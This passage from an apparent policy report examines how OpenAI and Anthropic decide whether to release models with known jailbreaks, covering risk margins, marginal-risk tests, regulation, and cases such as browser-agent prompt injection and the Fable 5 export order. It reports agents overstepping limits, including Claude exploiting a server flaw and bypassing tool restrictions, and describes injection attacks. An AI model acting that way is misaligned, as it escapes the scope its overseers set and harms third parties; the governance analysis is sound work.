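
OpenAI has to document its reasons for that judgement, which constrains it somewhat. For models covered by EU law, it also promises to carry out a new risk assessment and update its report to regulators if it has reasonable grounds to think that something has materially undermined those reasons. A serious incident could do so, as could further training that makes the model more capable. The company also considers every six months whether its most capable models need an updated report. It can skip this update if it plans to release a more capable model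 within a month, although a jailbreak of the older model could still do damage in the meantime.

### Safety margins in risk estimates

A safety margin allows for uncertainty in a risk estimate. If a company estimates a risk at 0.06% a year and its limit is 0.1%, the release passes without a margin. But if the estimate could easily be too low by a factor of two, the company should compare 0.12% with the limit, and the release fails.

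OpenAI promises "appropriate safety margins" and gives one example. When it couldn't rule out that a model had crossed a capability threshold, it treated the model as if it had, even without direct evidence. It also regards the results of any single round of capability testing as a lower bound, because people may later find tools or prompting methods that get more out of the same model.

This kind of margin covers uncertainty about the model's abilities, but a reviewer also needs a margin for uncertainty about the safeguards. If testers attack a model for three weeks and find no universal jailbreak, a cautious reviewer might assume that a more patient group would find one after six weeks, and ask whether the release would still be acceptable. OpenAI's example doesn't cover uncertainty about the safeguards, though it matters more for most known jailbreaks than uncertainty about the model's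 abilities.

Anthropic's early testing rules included a sixfold buffer, so that the company would notice a model approaching a dangerous threshold well before it got there. In October 2024, Anthropic replaced the buffer with a general requirement to estimate informally how further progress might change the results, because it said the science of evaluation wasn't mature enough to set the buffer's size precisely. That is a fair objection to the number six, but an informal estimate gives outsiders much less to check than a rough buffer does.

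### Safeguards judged sufficient for a capability level

Under its *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI asks whether a model's safeguards are good enough for its abilities. It can answer this without estimating the yearly probability of a disaster.

OpenAI's framework has two capability levels. A model with High capability significantly increases existing routes to severe harm, and OpenAI may deploy it only with safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the associated risk. A model with Critical capability creates a new kind of threat with no ready precedent, so it needs such safeguards during development too. The 2025 text also requires OpenAI to halt development of a Critical model until it has specified adequate safeguards. In September 2026, OpenAI rated Astra Critical for hacking, the first time it had given any model that rating.

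Staff judge whether safeguards are sufficient by choosing a measure for each one and setting a threshold it must meet. For resistance to jailbreaks, they might measure the time and money red-teamers need to succeed, or how often jailbreaks appeared in earlier releases. For monitoring, they might measure how long it takes to patch a known jailbreak, or how many accounts a red-teamer can create without detection. They must then show that the safeguards address every plausible known route to severe harm.

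Measurable targets work well for engineers, who can test whether they meet them. For instance, a company might require its staff to patch a published jailbreak within 24 hours and then find that they usually take 20. Reviewers still have to ask whether the target was right. If an attacker needs only five hours to get everything they want, patching within 20 hours meets the target but doesn't stop the attack.

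OpenAI hasn't published thresholds for deciding whether a remaining risk is acceptable, and it describes its list of measurements as illustrative. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an online commentary, calls the standard for High capability "super vague" and says it's unclear how much assurance would be enough. *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation practices* (Coggins, Saeri and colleagues, 2025), an analysis of the policy, makes the stronger claim stated in its title.

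That seems too strong if taken literally, since OpenAI does commit to having safeguards in place before it deploys a High model. But the same leaders who want to launch the model have the final say on whether its safeguards are sufficient. If they set a low standard, they can keep the commitment without reducing the risk much.

OpenAI claimed in the post *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) that it had strengthened what it means to "sufficiently minimize" a risk. One change supports this claim. OpenAI used to repeat its capability tests with the model's safeguards switched on, so a model that refused to answer scored low and looked safe, even if a jailbreak would have restored the dangerous answers. OpenAI now calls that approach flawed and assesses each safeguard separately.

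A vague standard can also lead a developer to hold back a model. In November 2026, OpenAI said it was holding back GPT-6.1 Astra because it needed more time to meet its safety standards. Strict safeguards can also require more computing. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) puts the computing overhead of the company's new monitoring at about 20%. These examples suggest that OpenAI does apply the test, but outsiders can't tell from them where it would draw the line next time.

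### Marginal risk and an invented example

Judging a release by its marginal risk makes sense if attackers can already get the same help from another model. Withholding the new model would then protect people very little and deprive legitimate users of its benefits.

In an invented example, existing AI models create a 0.38% chance each year of a severe event, such as a cyberattack that kills thousands of people. A company's new model has a known jailbreak, and releasing it would raise that chance to 0.40%. The release would fail a test that limits the total risk to 0.1%, but it would pass a test that allows any release adding less than 0.05 percentage points, because it adds only 0.02.

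Both results can be criticized. The total was already above the fixed limit, so that test would block every new model, even one that helped defenders and lowered the risk to 0.36%. Under the marginal test, five companies could each release a model that adds 0.02 percentage points, which would bring the total to 0.48%. The chance of at least one severe event over ten years would then rise from about 3.7% to about 4.7%.

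The increase goes unnoticed because each company measures from the level the previous one left. A fixed starting point would prevent this. If everyone measured from the original 0.38%, the first two releases would pass, and the third would fail because it would bring the total increase to 0.06 points. Companies would then have to agree on who may use the remaining allowance, which they have little incentive to do.

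A company could also apply the 0.1% limit only to harm done with its own model. Suppose the yearly chance of attackers causing harm with the new model is 0.12%, but 0.10 percentage points of that risk would remain if they had only older models. The new model's own risk is 0.12%, which exceeds the limit, while its marginal risk is still 0.02 percentage points. When a developer calls a risk small, reviewers need to ask which figure the developer means.

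Nobody can measure real risks to two hundredths of a percentage point, so in practice the test depends on a judgement about what attackers can already do. Companies may overestimate this if they look only at competitors' capabilities. A rival model that could write the same exploit adds little to the existing risk if its safeguards are very hard to get past. FAR.AI's cost estimates for finding a jailbreak suggest that models differ greatly in how hard they are to jailbreak.

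OpenAI and Anthropic define some of their capability thresholds against fixed baselines. OpenAI compares a model's help with biological weapons to the tools available in 2021, and Anthropic compares help with novel weapons to what people could do with the best AI models of 2023. A competitor's release in 2026 therefore can't make a dangerous model look less capable under these definitions, but it can still affect the company's later decision about how much protection the model needs.

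### OpenAI's clause on competitors' releases

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* includes marginal risk in its test for sufficient safeguards. When the company's Safety Advisory Group applies that test, it considers the risk from other companies' models and any public evidence about how well those companies protect them.

A separate clause lets OpenAI lower its requirements if another developer releases a model with High or Critical capability without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that this has happened. It must also judge that the change wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk, acknowledge the change publicly, keep its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and share information to support the claim that they are more protective.

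Suppose OpenAI's safeguards stop 95% of a standard set of attacks, and a competitor releases an equally capable model whose safeguards stop 60%. Under the clause, OpenAI might lower its figure to 70%, provided it admitted this and the overall risk stayed about the same. If another company then released a model that stopped only 20%, OpenAI could have grounds to go lower again. The clause keeps OpenAI from becoming the worst by requiring its safeguards to remain stronger than the other developer's, but it still allows OpenAI's standard to fall in response to the least careful company.

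Open-weight models make that requirement especially easy to meet. Users can remove much of these models' protection, so almost any safeguard on OpenAI's servers would be stronger. The decision would then depend mostly on the condition about overall risk, and OpenAI hasn't defined a "meaningful" increase. If it used the 0.05-point test from the invented example, repeated small reductions could all qualify.

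The public acknowledgement is valuable because customers, regulators and employees could challenge the decision. It would be more useful if OpenAI also had to publish its estimate of the total risk before and after the change.

### Why Anthropic dropped its implied commitment to pause

Anthropic's policy used to work more like a fixed limit. In version 2.2, from May 2025, Anthropic described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that "will keep risks below acceptable levels". This implied that the company would pause if it couldn't make a model safe enough. Anthropic removed that language in version 3.0, effective 24 February 2026.

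Anthropic justifies the change as a response to a collective action problem, in which everyone would be better off if all acted, but one party acting alone may lose out or even make things worse. The public's risk depends on every developer. If one developer pauses to improve its safeguards while the rest continue, it falls behind. Those with the weakest protections then set the pace of development, and the careful developer has less opportunity to do safety research and influence others. Anthropic therefore argues that pausing alone could make the world less safe. It says this situation hasn't arisen yet but is likely enough to prepare for.

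In the invented example, a company that cancelled its release would lower the yearly risk only from 0.40% to 0.38%. Cancelling could even raise the risk later if the company would otherwise have used its position to persuade competitors to improve their safeguards.

Anthropic's other reasons were that it often couldn't tell whether a model had definitely passed a threshold, which made it hard to persuade anyone else to act, and that US politics had turned against regulation. It also said a single company couldn't provide some of the protections that advanced models might need. The research organisation RAND, for example, considers it currently impossible to protect a model against top-priority operations by the most capable state hackers. Anthropic could have made its future requirements easy enough to meet, but thought this would defeat their purpose.

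The collective-action argument is strongest against a long, open-ended pause and much weaker against the delays a jailbreak usually requires. A company that spends three weeks repairing a classifier will probably remain among the leading developers, and it can continue its safety research in the meantime. Any developer can also make the argument, because each can consider itself more responsible than its rivals. A reviewer should therefore ask how long the proposed delay would be and what the company would lose.

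### What replaced the commitment

Anthropic now separates what it will do on its own from what it recommends for the whole industry. It promises to keep its protections against chemical and biological weapons at least as strong as they are now. It also recommends that developers make a "strong argument" that their models won't make catastrophic harm significantly more likely. Anthropic expects to meet this recommendation for known chemical and biological weapons but doesn't guarantee it, partly because attackers keep adapting.

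Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations, both involving models that could largely automate AI research. The first is when it has such a model, or will soon, and there is clear evidence that no competitor is close. It will then delay as needed until it can argue strongly that the risk of catastrophe is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. The second is when all competitors with such models can make strong safety arguments. Anthropic will then delay until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs. It may also pause in other cases, and says it would "strongly consider" doing so to make its models safer.

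These promises don't cover most jailbreaks. If testers found a way to get chemical weapons instructions from a model that couldn't automate AI research, Anthropic would have to keep its protections as strong as before, but it hasn't explicitly promised to delay the launch if it can't do so. Williams and Freund also find it unclear whether the company would pause if it failed to meet its remaining commitments.

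Marginal risk now has a formal place in Anthropic's Risk Reports. If the company concludes that AI systems like its own impose a high risk across the industry, and it relies partly on marginal risk to justify going ahead, it has to include four things in the report:

- how its models and safeguards compare with competitors'
- how that comparison affected its assessment
- the benefits of continuing
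- what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation

If the argument plays a major role in the decision, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must also approve the report.

Anthropic also promises to acknowledge when its models pose a significant absolute risk, even if they add little to the total. In the invented example, if it reported that the release adds 0.02 points, it would also have to acknowledge that the model's own risk was significant. This improves on a marginal test that hides the total, but Anthropic still decides whether the total is high enough for the extra requirements to apply.

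### GovAI researchers' objections and partial agreement

Williams and Freund of GovAI initially disliked the new policy. Their main concern was that Anthropic is more likely to release models with unacceptable risks without the commitment to pause. Pausing would have shown that Anthropic considered the danger serious, while breaking the commitment would have caused a scandal and might have led regulators to step in. They doubt that people will react as strongly to a Risk Report in which the company calls the risk unacceptable and explains why it is going ahead anyway.

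Critics of Anthropic's policy change also worry that the many companies that modelled their policies on Anthropic's could use the change as an excuse to weaken their own without publishing more in return. Some people lost trust in Anthropic because they had understood the commitment as binding, and the company hadn't corrected them. Critics argue that if the main problem is that no company can act alone, Anthropic should push harder for regulation.

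Williams and Freund agree that the collective action problem is real, and they had already thought Anthropic was unlikely to pause. The old commitment also had an escape clause. In the 2023 version, Anthropic could loosen its restrictions only in an extreme emergency, such as when a reckless developer was about to cause a global catastrophe. Anthropic later broadened the clause to cover any competitor that had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Version 3.0 therefore made an existing condition much more prominent.

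They compare three choices Anthropic had: keep its promise and fall behind, keep the promise but use the escape clause, or drop the promise and explain why. They prefer the last. Using the escape clause would have given the company a reason to claim that its models added little risk even when they added a lot. The old policy also created a similar incentive not to declare that a model had reached a threshold, because doing so could trigger expensive safeguards or a pause.

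Their overall view became more positive, mainly because Anthropic kept its existing safeguards and promised to publish more about its reasoning. But the new policy doesn't remove the incentive to understate marginal risk. Anthropic still compares itself with competitors to justify a risky release, and it has limited information about their safeguards. An outside reviewer with access to several companies' test results could make that comparison more reliably.

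### Benefits weighed against risks

Anthropic weighs benefits against risks in its Risk Reports. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* doesn't list benefits among the factors for judging residual risk, though OpenAI's leaders may well think about them.

Weighing benefits makes sense because a company can always reduce risk by releasing nothing. To continue the invented example, suppose a severe event would kill 5,000 people. A release that raises the yearly chance of that event by 0.02 percentage points would cause one additional death a year on average. If doctors and researchers using the model would save 50 lives a year, the release looks clearly worthwhile.

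That comparison can mislead if it considers only a full release and no release. Suppose the company could restrict advanced hacking abilities to verified users, which would still save 49.5 of the 50 lives a year and remove nearly all the added risk. Giving everyone those abilities would then save another half a life a year but cause about one death. The benefits therefore justify releasing the model only with the restriction. When a developer defends releasing a model with a known jailbreak by listing the model's benefits, reviewers should ask which of them a narrower release would lose.

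The estimates may also be badly wrong. If the release actually raises the risk by 0.2 points, the expected deaths rise to ten a year. The company can observe many of the benefits within months, because customers report and pay for them, but it may have no evidence about a rare catastrophe until one happens. This makes it easy to dismiss the risk as speculation while treating the benefits as facts.

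Even accurate totals of benefits and harms don't show who gains and who loses. The company and its customers receive much of the benefit, while many of the people a cyberattack might harm have never used the model or agreed to the risk. Some people would accept the release because it saves more lives overall. Others would cap the risk to the public whatever the benefits, as the fixed limit does.

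### Legal duties to reach a safe result

Legislators can require companies to keep risks acceptable. If a developer then releases a model with a dangerous jailbreak, a regulator can ask whether the risk was acceptable. If the law instead requires companies to follow and publish a process for managing risks, the regulator can ask whether the developer followed that process.

Article 9 of the EU's AI Act covers high-risk AI systems, such as those that employers use to select job applicants, but not general-purpose models as such. Once it applies, providers will have to manage risks so that the residual risk from each hazard, and the overall residual risk, "is judged to be acceptable". They must first reduce risks through design as far as technically feasible, then control those they can't eliminate, and give users the information they need. They must also test the system against metrics and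 probabilistic thresholds chosen beforehand.

For example, an applicant might hide instructions in a CV that tell the system to rank that CV first. The provider would have to set a threshold for such attacks before testing, reduce their success rate, and judge whether the remaining risk was acceptable. The Act sets no general threshold, so the provider makes the first judgement and may have to defend it to the authorities.

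The EU has a code of practice for the most advanced general-purpose models. Signing is voluntary, but companies that don't sign must still show that they meet the AI Act's requirements. Signatories agree to define in advance how they will decide whether a risk is acceptable, normally with measurable risk tiers. They must include a safety margin for errors in their tests, later improvements in the model and the possibility that people will get around its safeguards. They may go ahead only if they determine that the risks are acceptable. Otherwise, they must take measures such as adding safeguards, restricting the model or withdrawing it.

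This explains much of the language in OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, the company's public summary of how it follows the code. The code requires an acceptable result, but each company largely defines what counts as acceptable. If OpenAI told the AI Office that 31 hours of expert effort was enough protection against hacking, officials could question its reasoning but couldn't point to a number in the code that it had failed to meet.

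### Legal duties to follow and publish a process

California's SB 53 requires large developers to write, publish and follow a framework that describes how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, and how they review whether their safeguards are adequate when deciding to deploy a model. The law also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about these risks. It doesn't set a maximum level of risk or ban releases that exceed one.

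A developer could therefore comply with this part of the law by publishing a weak test for known jailbreaks and applying it faithfully, while it would face greater legal risk if it published a strict test and ignored it. The law gives companies a reason to promise less, but it also lets the state enforce promises that used to be voluntary.

A promise can therefore be easier or harder to enforce depending on which document contains it. California might find it harder to act if Anthropic broke a promise that appeared only in its voluntary *Responsible Scaling Policy* than if the same promise were in the company's legal compliance framework.

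The version of New York's RAISE Act that the legislature passed in June 2025 would have prohibited large developers from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. A court could then have asked whether releasing a model with a known jailbreak was unreasonable, even if the company had followed its own procedures. The final version dropped this prohibition and, like California's law, requires developers to publish and follow a safety framework.

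Anthropic groups the Californian, New York and EU rules as requirements to create and publish safety frameworks. That describes the two American laws well but omits an important part of the EU code, whose signatories also agree not to proceed when they find a risk unacceptable.

NIST's voluntary AI Risk Management Framework advises organisations to decide whether development or deployment should proceed, and to stop when a risk is unacceptable, for example when severe harm is already occurring. By design, it lets organisations choose how much risk to tolerate. It also recommends documenting the residual risks for the people who buy and use their systems. A company that builds a customer-service agent on another developer's model could use that documentation to see which prompt injections still work, and decide whether to let the agent issue refunds without a person's approval.

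## Decisions taken with known weaknesses, before and after release

A company that knows about an unfixed weakness can release the product with extra protections, limit who may use it, restrict its most dangerous abilities, or withhold it. Between them, OpenAI and Anthropic have done all four since 2025. Neither company fully controls the outcome. In June 2026, the US government intervened three days after Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5, and the model was offline for almost three weeks.

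### ChatGPT agent: released with added safeguards

In July 2025 OpenAI released ChatGPT agent to paying customers. It could browse the web, run code and read from services the user had connected, such as an email account. A prompt injection could therefore do much more damage than in an ordinary chatbot.

OpenAI knew it couldn't prevent every such attack. It trained the model to resist them and ran monitors to catch them, but it also limited what a successful attack could achieve. The agent had to ask before taking actions with real consequences, such as buying something. For some sensitive tasks, including sending email, the user had to watch it work. OpenAI trained it to refuse bank transfers and launched it without ChatGPT's memory feature, which might have let an attacker extract details from the user's earlier conversations.

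Customers took on part of the risk. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, advised them to give the agent only the access it needed for each task. The advice is sensible, but to follow it, ordinary people must judge which of their accounts an attacker might reach through a web page they haven't seen yet.

According to the product's system card, OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the agent could help a novice cause severe biological harm, but it treated the agent as if it could and switched on the stronger safeguards that its *Preparedness Framework* requires at that level of capability. These included classifiers that ran on all traffic and a process for banning users. For prompt injection, by contrast, OpenAI accepted a weakness it knew to be real and tried to contain the damage.

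Government testers at CAISI soon demonstrated an attack on the released agent that might get around its containment by letting someone act directly on the user's logged-in websites, so the agent would never ask the user for permission. OpenAI fixed the vulnerabilities within one business day of receiving the report. AISI, another government tester, sent more than a dozen reports about the biological safeguards in ChatGPT agent and GPT-5, and some of them led OpenAI to change its software or retrain its classifiers.

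OpenAI published test results for prompt injection in the system card and considered its protections good enough to launch. It didn't say what result would have stopped the launch or who accepted the remaining risk.

### Anthropic's browser agent: a limited release that grew

Anthropic started more cautiously with a similar product. In August 2025 it offered Claude for Chrome, an extension that lets the model operate a web browser, to 1,000 subscribers on its most expensive individual plan. It reported at launch that across 123 test cases, prompt injections succeeded 23.6% of the time without the new safeguards and 11.2% of the time with them. In one test, a malicious email led an unprotected version of the agent to delete the user's messages without asking.

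A rate of 11.2% is very high for software that can read somebody's email. Anthropic called the release a research preview and said it wanted the rates much closer to zero before offering the product more widely. Until then, the agent could not open certain kinds of website, such as financial services, and had to ask before publishing, buying or sharing personal data. Releasing it to a small group of users limited the number of potential victims and gave Anthropic examples of real browsing that its own testers might not have thought of.

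Anthropic then widened access as its test results improved.

| Date | What Anthropic tested | Attack success rate with safeguards | Who could use the browser agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | 123 test cases | 11.2% | 1,000 subscribers |
| November 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 against an adaptive attacker | About 1% | Everyone on the same plan |
| May 2026 | Claude Opus 4.8, with reasoning | 0.5% | All paid plans, since December 2025 |
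| July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 in 129 scenarios | No successes reported | All paid plans |

Anthropic changed the attacks as well as the model, so the figures don't form a single trend. Without safeguards, attacks on Opus 4.8 succeeded 31.5% of the time, up from 23.6% in the first test nine months earlier. This is probably because the attackers in the later test were better, not because the newer model was easier to fool. If so, the fall from 11.2% to 0.5% understates how much the protections improved.

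This decision comes closest in this section to a proper staged release. Anthropic disclosed the weakness, gave the product to few people, stated a rough condition for going further and published new measurements when it expanded access. But the condition, "much closer to zero", had no number attached. If Anthropic had committed in August to a maximum of, say, 2% against an adaptive attacker, outsiders could have checked in November whether it had kept its word. The measured rate also doesn't measure how many attacks users met. A rate of 1% may mean very few victims when only 1,000 people use the agent and hardly any websites target it, but many more once the agent is popular enough for criminals to plant instructions where it will find them.

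### GPT-6 Astra: a restricted capability

OpenAI restricted what most users could do with GPT-6 Astra instead of who could use it. It began releasing the model on 3 September 2026, two days after rating it Critical for hacking. Axios reported that only a small group of testers would get the full hacking abilities, and the version for general customers refuses advanced hacking requests.

The decision makes sense if most of the model's benefit comes from other uses. An accountant or a translator loses nothing when the model won't write an exploit, and the people with the strongest case for using that ability can apply for access. Restricting access also means the company has fewer people to monitor.

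However, the ability is still in the model that everyone else uses. Refusals, classifiers and other safeguards restrict it, but a jailbreak can get past them. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* doesn't specify what share of attacks may get through all these safeguards in a model rated Critical. To compare Astra's safeguards with those of GPT-5.6, a reviewer would need the same experts to attack both complete systems.

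A restriction of this kind also makes the harm from a mistake depend on the model's abilities. Releasing Astra could be riskier than releasing GPT-5.6 even if Astra's safeguards were twice as hard to break, because a successful attacker would get a model that is better at hacking.

### GPT-6.1 Astra: withheld for its own conduct

OpenAI had planned to release the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, in October 2026. In late September, Reuters, citing *The Wall Street Journal*, reported that OpenAI had shelved the release after internal tests. The reported problem was that the model did not reliably stay within the scope people had authorised for it, rather than an outside attack. OpenAI was still holding the model back in November.

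Most safeguards against jailbreaks do little to stop an agent from taking unauthorized actions that its user didn't request. A safety classifier detects harmful requests, but the request can be innocent. For example, a user might ask an agent to collect data for a report, and the agent might bypass a login page to get it. Identifying and banning malicious users doesn't help either, because this user isn't malicious.

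Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes cases in which Claude used a basic software flaw to run commands on someone's server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, and worked around a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee. Claude also used link-shortening services to get around limits in its web-fetching tool. Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state and local government agencies. Anthropic notified each agency and briefed the White House. It considers the real-world impact minimal, but it withheld the organisations' names and many details, so readers have to rely on its assessment.

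The last example also matters for prompt injection, because narrow permissions limit the damage from a hijacked assistant only if the model stays within them. A model that gets around such limits to finish an ordinary task might also do so for an attacker. A reviewer who has accepted a known prompt-injection weakness because the agent has narrow permissions should therefore check whether the software enforces those permissions or the model is only instructed to follow them.

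OpenAI's delay of GPT-6.1 Astra shows that companies don't always find a reason to launch. The case is harder to learn from because OpenAI hasn't published how often the model exceeded its authority, how serious the cases were, or what result would allow a release. The decision also doesn't show how OpenAI would treat a jailbreak of equal severity. Most customers would never notice a jailbreak problem, but a model that misbehaves during their ordinary work would damage the product, so safety and commercial interest both favoured a delay.

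### Claude Fable 5: the release and the Amazon report

According to Understanding AI, Anthropic decided in April 2026 not to offer its Mythos model to the general public because of the model's hacking abilities. On 9 June it released the next generation in two forms. A small number of trusted organisations received Mythos 5 for defensive work, and the general public received Fable 5, the same model with much stricter safeguards.

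The company expected jailbreaks and relied on its layered safeguards and wide classifier safety margin to keep jailbreaks from reaching the most dangerous abilities. The government apparently knew about the plan. A person close to Anthropic, which is a party to the dispute, told Reuters that the company had worked with officials to test Fable 5 and received their approval to deploy it, according to iTnews' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*.

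Within days, researchers at Amazon, which sells access to Anthropic's models, found a way around the safeguards. They got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code demonstrating how to exploit one of them. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, passed the information to the administration, according to Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*. Brown (2026), in *The White House vs. Anthropic's New AI Model*, cites an Axios report that Amazon had described the abilities it accessed as a national security threat.

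On Friday 12 June, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to obtain a licence before giving any foreign national access to either model. The order covered foreign nationals inside and outside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. Anthropic announced the same day, in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), that it would disable both models for all customers. Its other models stayed available.

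Anthropic suspended access for everyone, although the government had not ordered a shutdown for Americans. It later explained that the order took effect immediately and that it had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it could comply only by suspending everyone. This part of the account is plausible, since few online services know their users' citizenship. The explanation also reveals a gap in the release plan, which included ways to block a request or send it to a weaker model, but apparently no way to withdraw the model from one group of people and keep serving the rest.

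### The government's reasons

Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, signed the order. Reuters, which saw a copy, reported that he warned of an unacceptable risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might obtain the models. Bloomberg also saw the letter and reported that Lutnick did not explain why the restrictions were necessary, according to The Straits Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*. Both accounts can be accurate, because the laws Lutnick cited allow controls on civilian technology that a foreign military could use for intelligence. He had to name that danger to use those laws, but he could do so without explaining how Fable 5 created it. Anthropic also complained that the letter contained no specific details of the security concern.

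Two days after the order, a senior administration official also blamed Anthropic's "recklessness" in dealing with the reported weakness and said it had damaged the government's trust (Lawrence, 2026, *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*). On this view, Anthropic's response mattered more to the decision than the jailbreak did. The two could both have contributed, because a regulator that would tolerate a weakness if the company seemed to take it seriously may act if the company calls it trivial.

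The legal power was a poor fit for the problem. The Commerce Department relied on a power over emerging technologies in a 2018 law. According to The Straits Times' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), one export control expert said the department had never used this power. Other experts doubted that it applied. Companies usually keep a model like Fable 5 on their own servers and let people use it remotely instead of exporting it, and the export regulations don't control remote access. Reddie similarly says that lawmakers designed these rules for goods, software and technical information that cross a border.

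Restricting access by nationality also does little about the danger Amazon had reported. An American criminal could have used the same jailbreak without breaking the export order, and the order barred Anthropic's foreign employees from using the model even to fix the jailbreak.

Politics may have played a part. Earlier in the year, Anthropic had refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, and the administration had put the company on a national security blacklist. Brown, writing in the libertarian magazine *Reason*, thinks the order looks like payback, though Anthropic didn't accuse the government of retaliation. The order came directly after Amazon's report, which offers some support for the official explanation, but officials might still have treated a company they liked more gently.

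### Anthropic's defence and its limits

In its statement of 12 June, Anthropic argued that the Amazon researchers had found only a few minor, already known vulnerabilities, which other public models could find without a jailbreak. It called the order disproportionate and argued that if the government withdrew every model with a narrow jailbreak, developers would have to stop releasing new models. This is hardly an exaggeration, since AISI has found universal jailbreaks in every system it tested.

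On Sunday 14 June, more than 80 security executives and experts, including some from Nvidia and Adobe, sent an open letter supporting the company and asking the administration to lift the restrictions. They know the field far better than most politicians, and many defend networks for a living, so a dangerous release would hurt them. They are also the kind of customers who lose most when a good tool for finding vulnerabilities disappears.

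Anthropic later tested its claim by giving the same task to less capable models. Several, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same vulnerabilities, and all eight models it tried could produce the exploit demonstration. If this is right, then for the reported vulnerabilities at least, blocking Fable 5 denied Chinese military intelligence nothing, because a Chinese model could do the same work.

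Those tests show only that other models could match what the Amazon researchers happened to extract. Officials had to judge how dangerous the jailbreak was, which would also require trying it on harder targets that only a Mythos-class model could handle. Anthropic says the technique exposed no abilities unique to Mythos, but it has published only that conclusion, which it had an obvious interest in reaching. The model comparisons also rest solely on Anthropic's account.

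A more general objection to the government's approach doesn't depend on Anthropic's evidence. The company wrote in its June statement that the state should be able to block unsafe deployments through a legal process that is transparent, fair and based on technical facts. No such process existed. Officials had a report from a third party, no agreed way to rate it and a law written for other purposes, so they could either do nothing or stop the export of the whole model.

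### How the models came back

Anthropic's technical staff met officials almost every day after the order. On 15 June they went to the Commerce Department, where the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, joined the talks. Both sides had reasons to settle. The government wanted assurances that nobody could use the models to harm the country. Anthropic, recently valued at more than $900 billion, had filed confidentially to go public, and its best products were offline.

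Mythos 5 returned before Fable 5, although it had fewer safeguards. On 26 June Lutnick wrote that "appropriate safeguards are in place to permit certain trusted partners" to use it. Anthropic no longer needed a licence to give access to certain named organisations, their foreign employees or its own foreign employees. The government knew these organisations, so the weaker safeguards mattered less, whereas Fable 5 would be open to anyone who signed up.

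Fable 5 returned with the retrained classifier. Anthropic says the classifier blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases, and that in the rest the model may give information that isn't detailed enough to help an attacker. Anthropic didn't publish how many attempts the 99% is based on, or how many more harmless coding requests the retrained classifier flags. The figure also covers only one technique, so it doesn't show how well the classifier blocks variations designed to get past it.

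The new classifier is a strange fix, given Anthropic's argument that the jailbreak only reached behaviour inside its safety margin. By that reasoning, programmers now put up with more false positives to stop something nearly harmless. The classifier is easier to understand as a concession made to reach an agreement with the government than as a response to the severity of the jailbreak.

CAISI tested both the old and the new safeguards. Anthropic says CAISI's researchers agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong", but that judgement has been made public only by Anthropic. If the old safeguards already deserved that description, that would suggest the June order wasn't based on a technical finding that they were weak.

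Miller (2026) reported in *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* that the Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June after reviewing the national security concerns. Fable 5 became available again worldwide on 1 July. Anthropic had promised to give the government earlier access to its most advanced models and their safeguards, so that officials could test both before a broad release. It also promised to assign staff to work with the government's testers, contribute computing power to joint research, and share its reports on malicious users before publishing them.

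These promises change who learns about a weakness before a launch, but they don't settle who decides what to do about it. Neither side has said how well the new classifier had to perform, or what kind of jailbreak would lead to another order. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, called the outcome a "fragile truce". The uncertainty also affected OpenAI. The administration had asked it to limit its new GPT-5.6 to vetted partners, according to Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*. OpenAI later released that model to the public.

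### How developers learn that a decision needs another look

A company has to learn of a problem before it can reconsider a release. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* lists several sources of such information, including automated monitoring, employees, user complaints, regulators and the press. Staff then decide whether the event counts as a safety incident and how severe it is, and a response team investigates its cause and extent. Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report lists a bug bounty and offline monitoring, which means reviewing conversations after they happen, among the company's safeguards against biological weapons.

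Attackers can use a jailbreak until the company discovers it and then fixes it, and companies tend to advertise the repair time. If criminals use a technique unnoticed for three weeks and engineers then patch it in a day, the criminals have had 22 days, and halving the repair time would hardly help. When contractors misused a key to Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the company took about two weeks to learn of the problem and 90 minutes to contain it, so better monitoring would have helped far more than faster containment.

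Monitoring also can't find problems in activity that isn't recorded, as with the conversations on Anthropic's contractor platforms. A reviewer who accepts a weakness on condition that the model is monitored should ask for proof that monitoring covers every route to the model.

Once a company confirms a problem, it can patch the specific attack, make a classifier stricter, limit a feature to some users or withdraw the model. A patch is usually the quickest and least disruptive of these but also the easiest to overrate, so engineers should test it with new variations of the attack, preferably written by people who didn't build the patch. In the Fable 5 case, CAISI's retest served this purpose. Withdrawing the model is the surest remedy, but the developer of an open-weight model can't do it.

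### OpenAI's six-monthly check

A dangerous weakness can also become more serious gradually, with no single event to alert the developer, as users connect the model to more of their accounts or attackers get better at exploiting the weakness. A regular review can catch these changes.

OpenAI decides every six months whether to update the Model Report, the document it prepares for EU regulators, for its most capable models. It considers an update unnecessary in any of three situations:

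- the model's capabilities haven't materially changed since the last update
- the company plans to release a more capable model in less than a month
- the model counts as similarly safe or safer under the EU's code of practice

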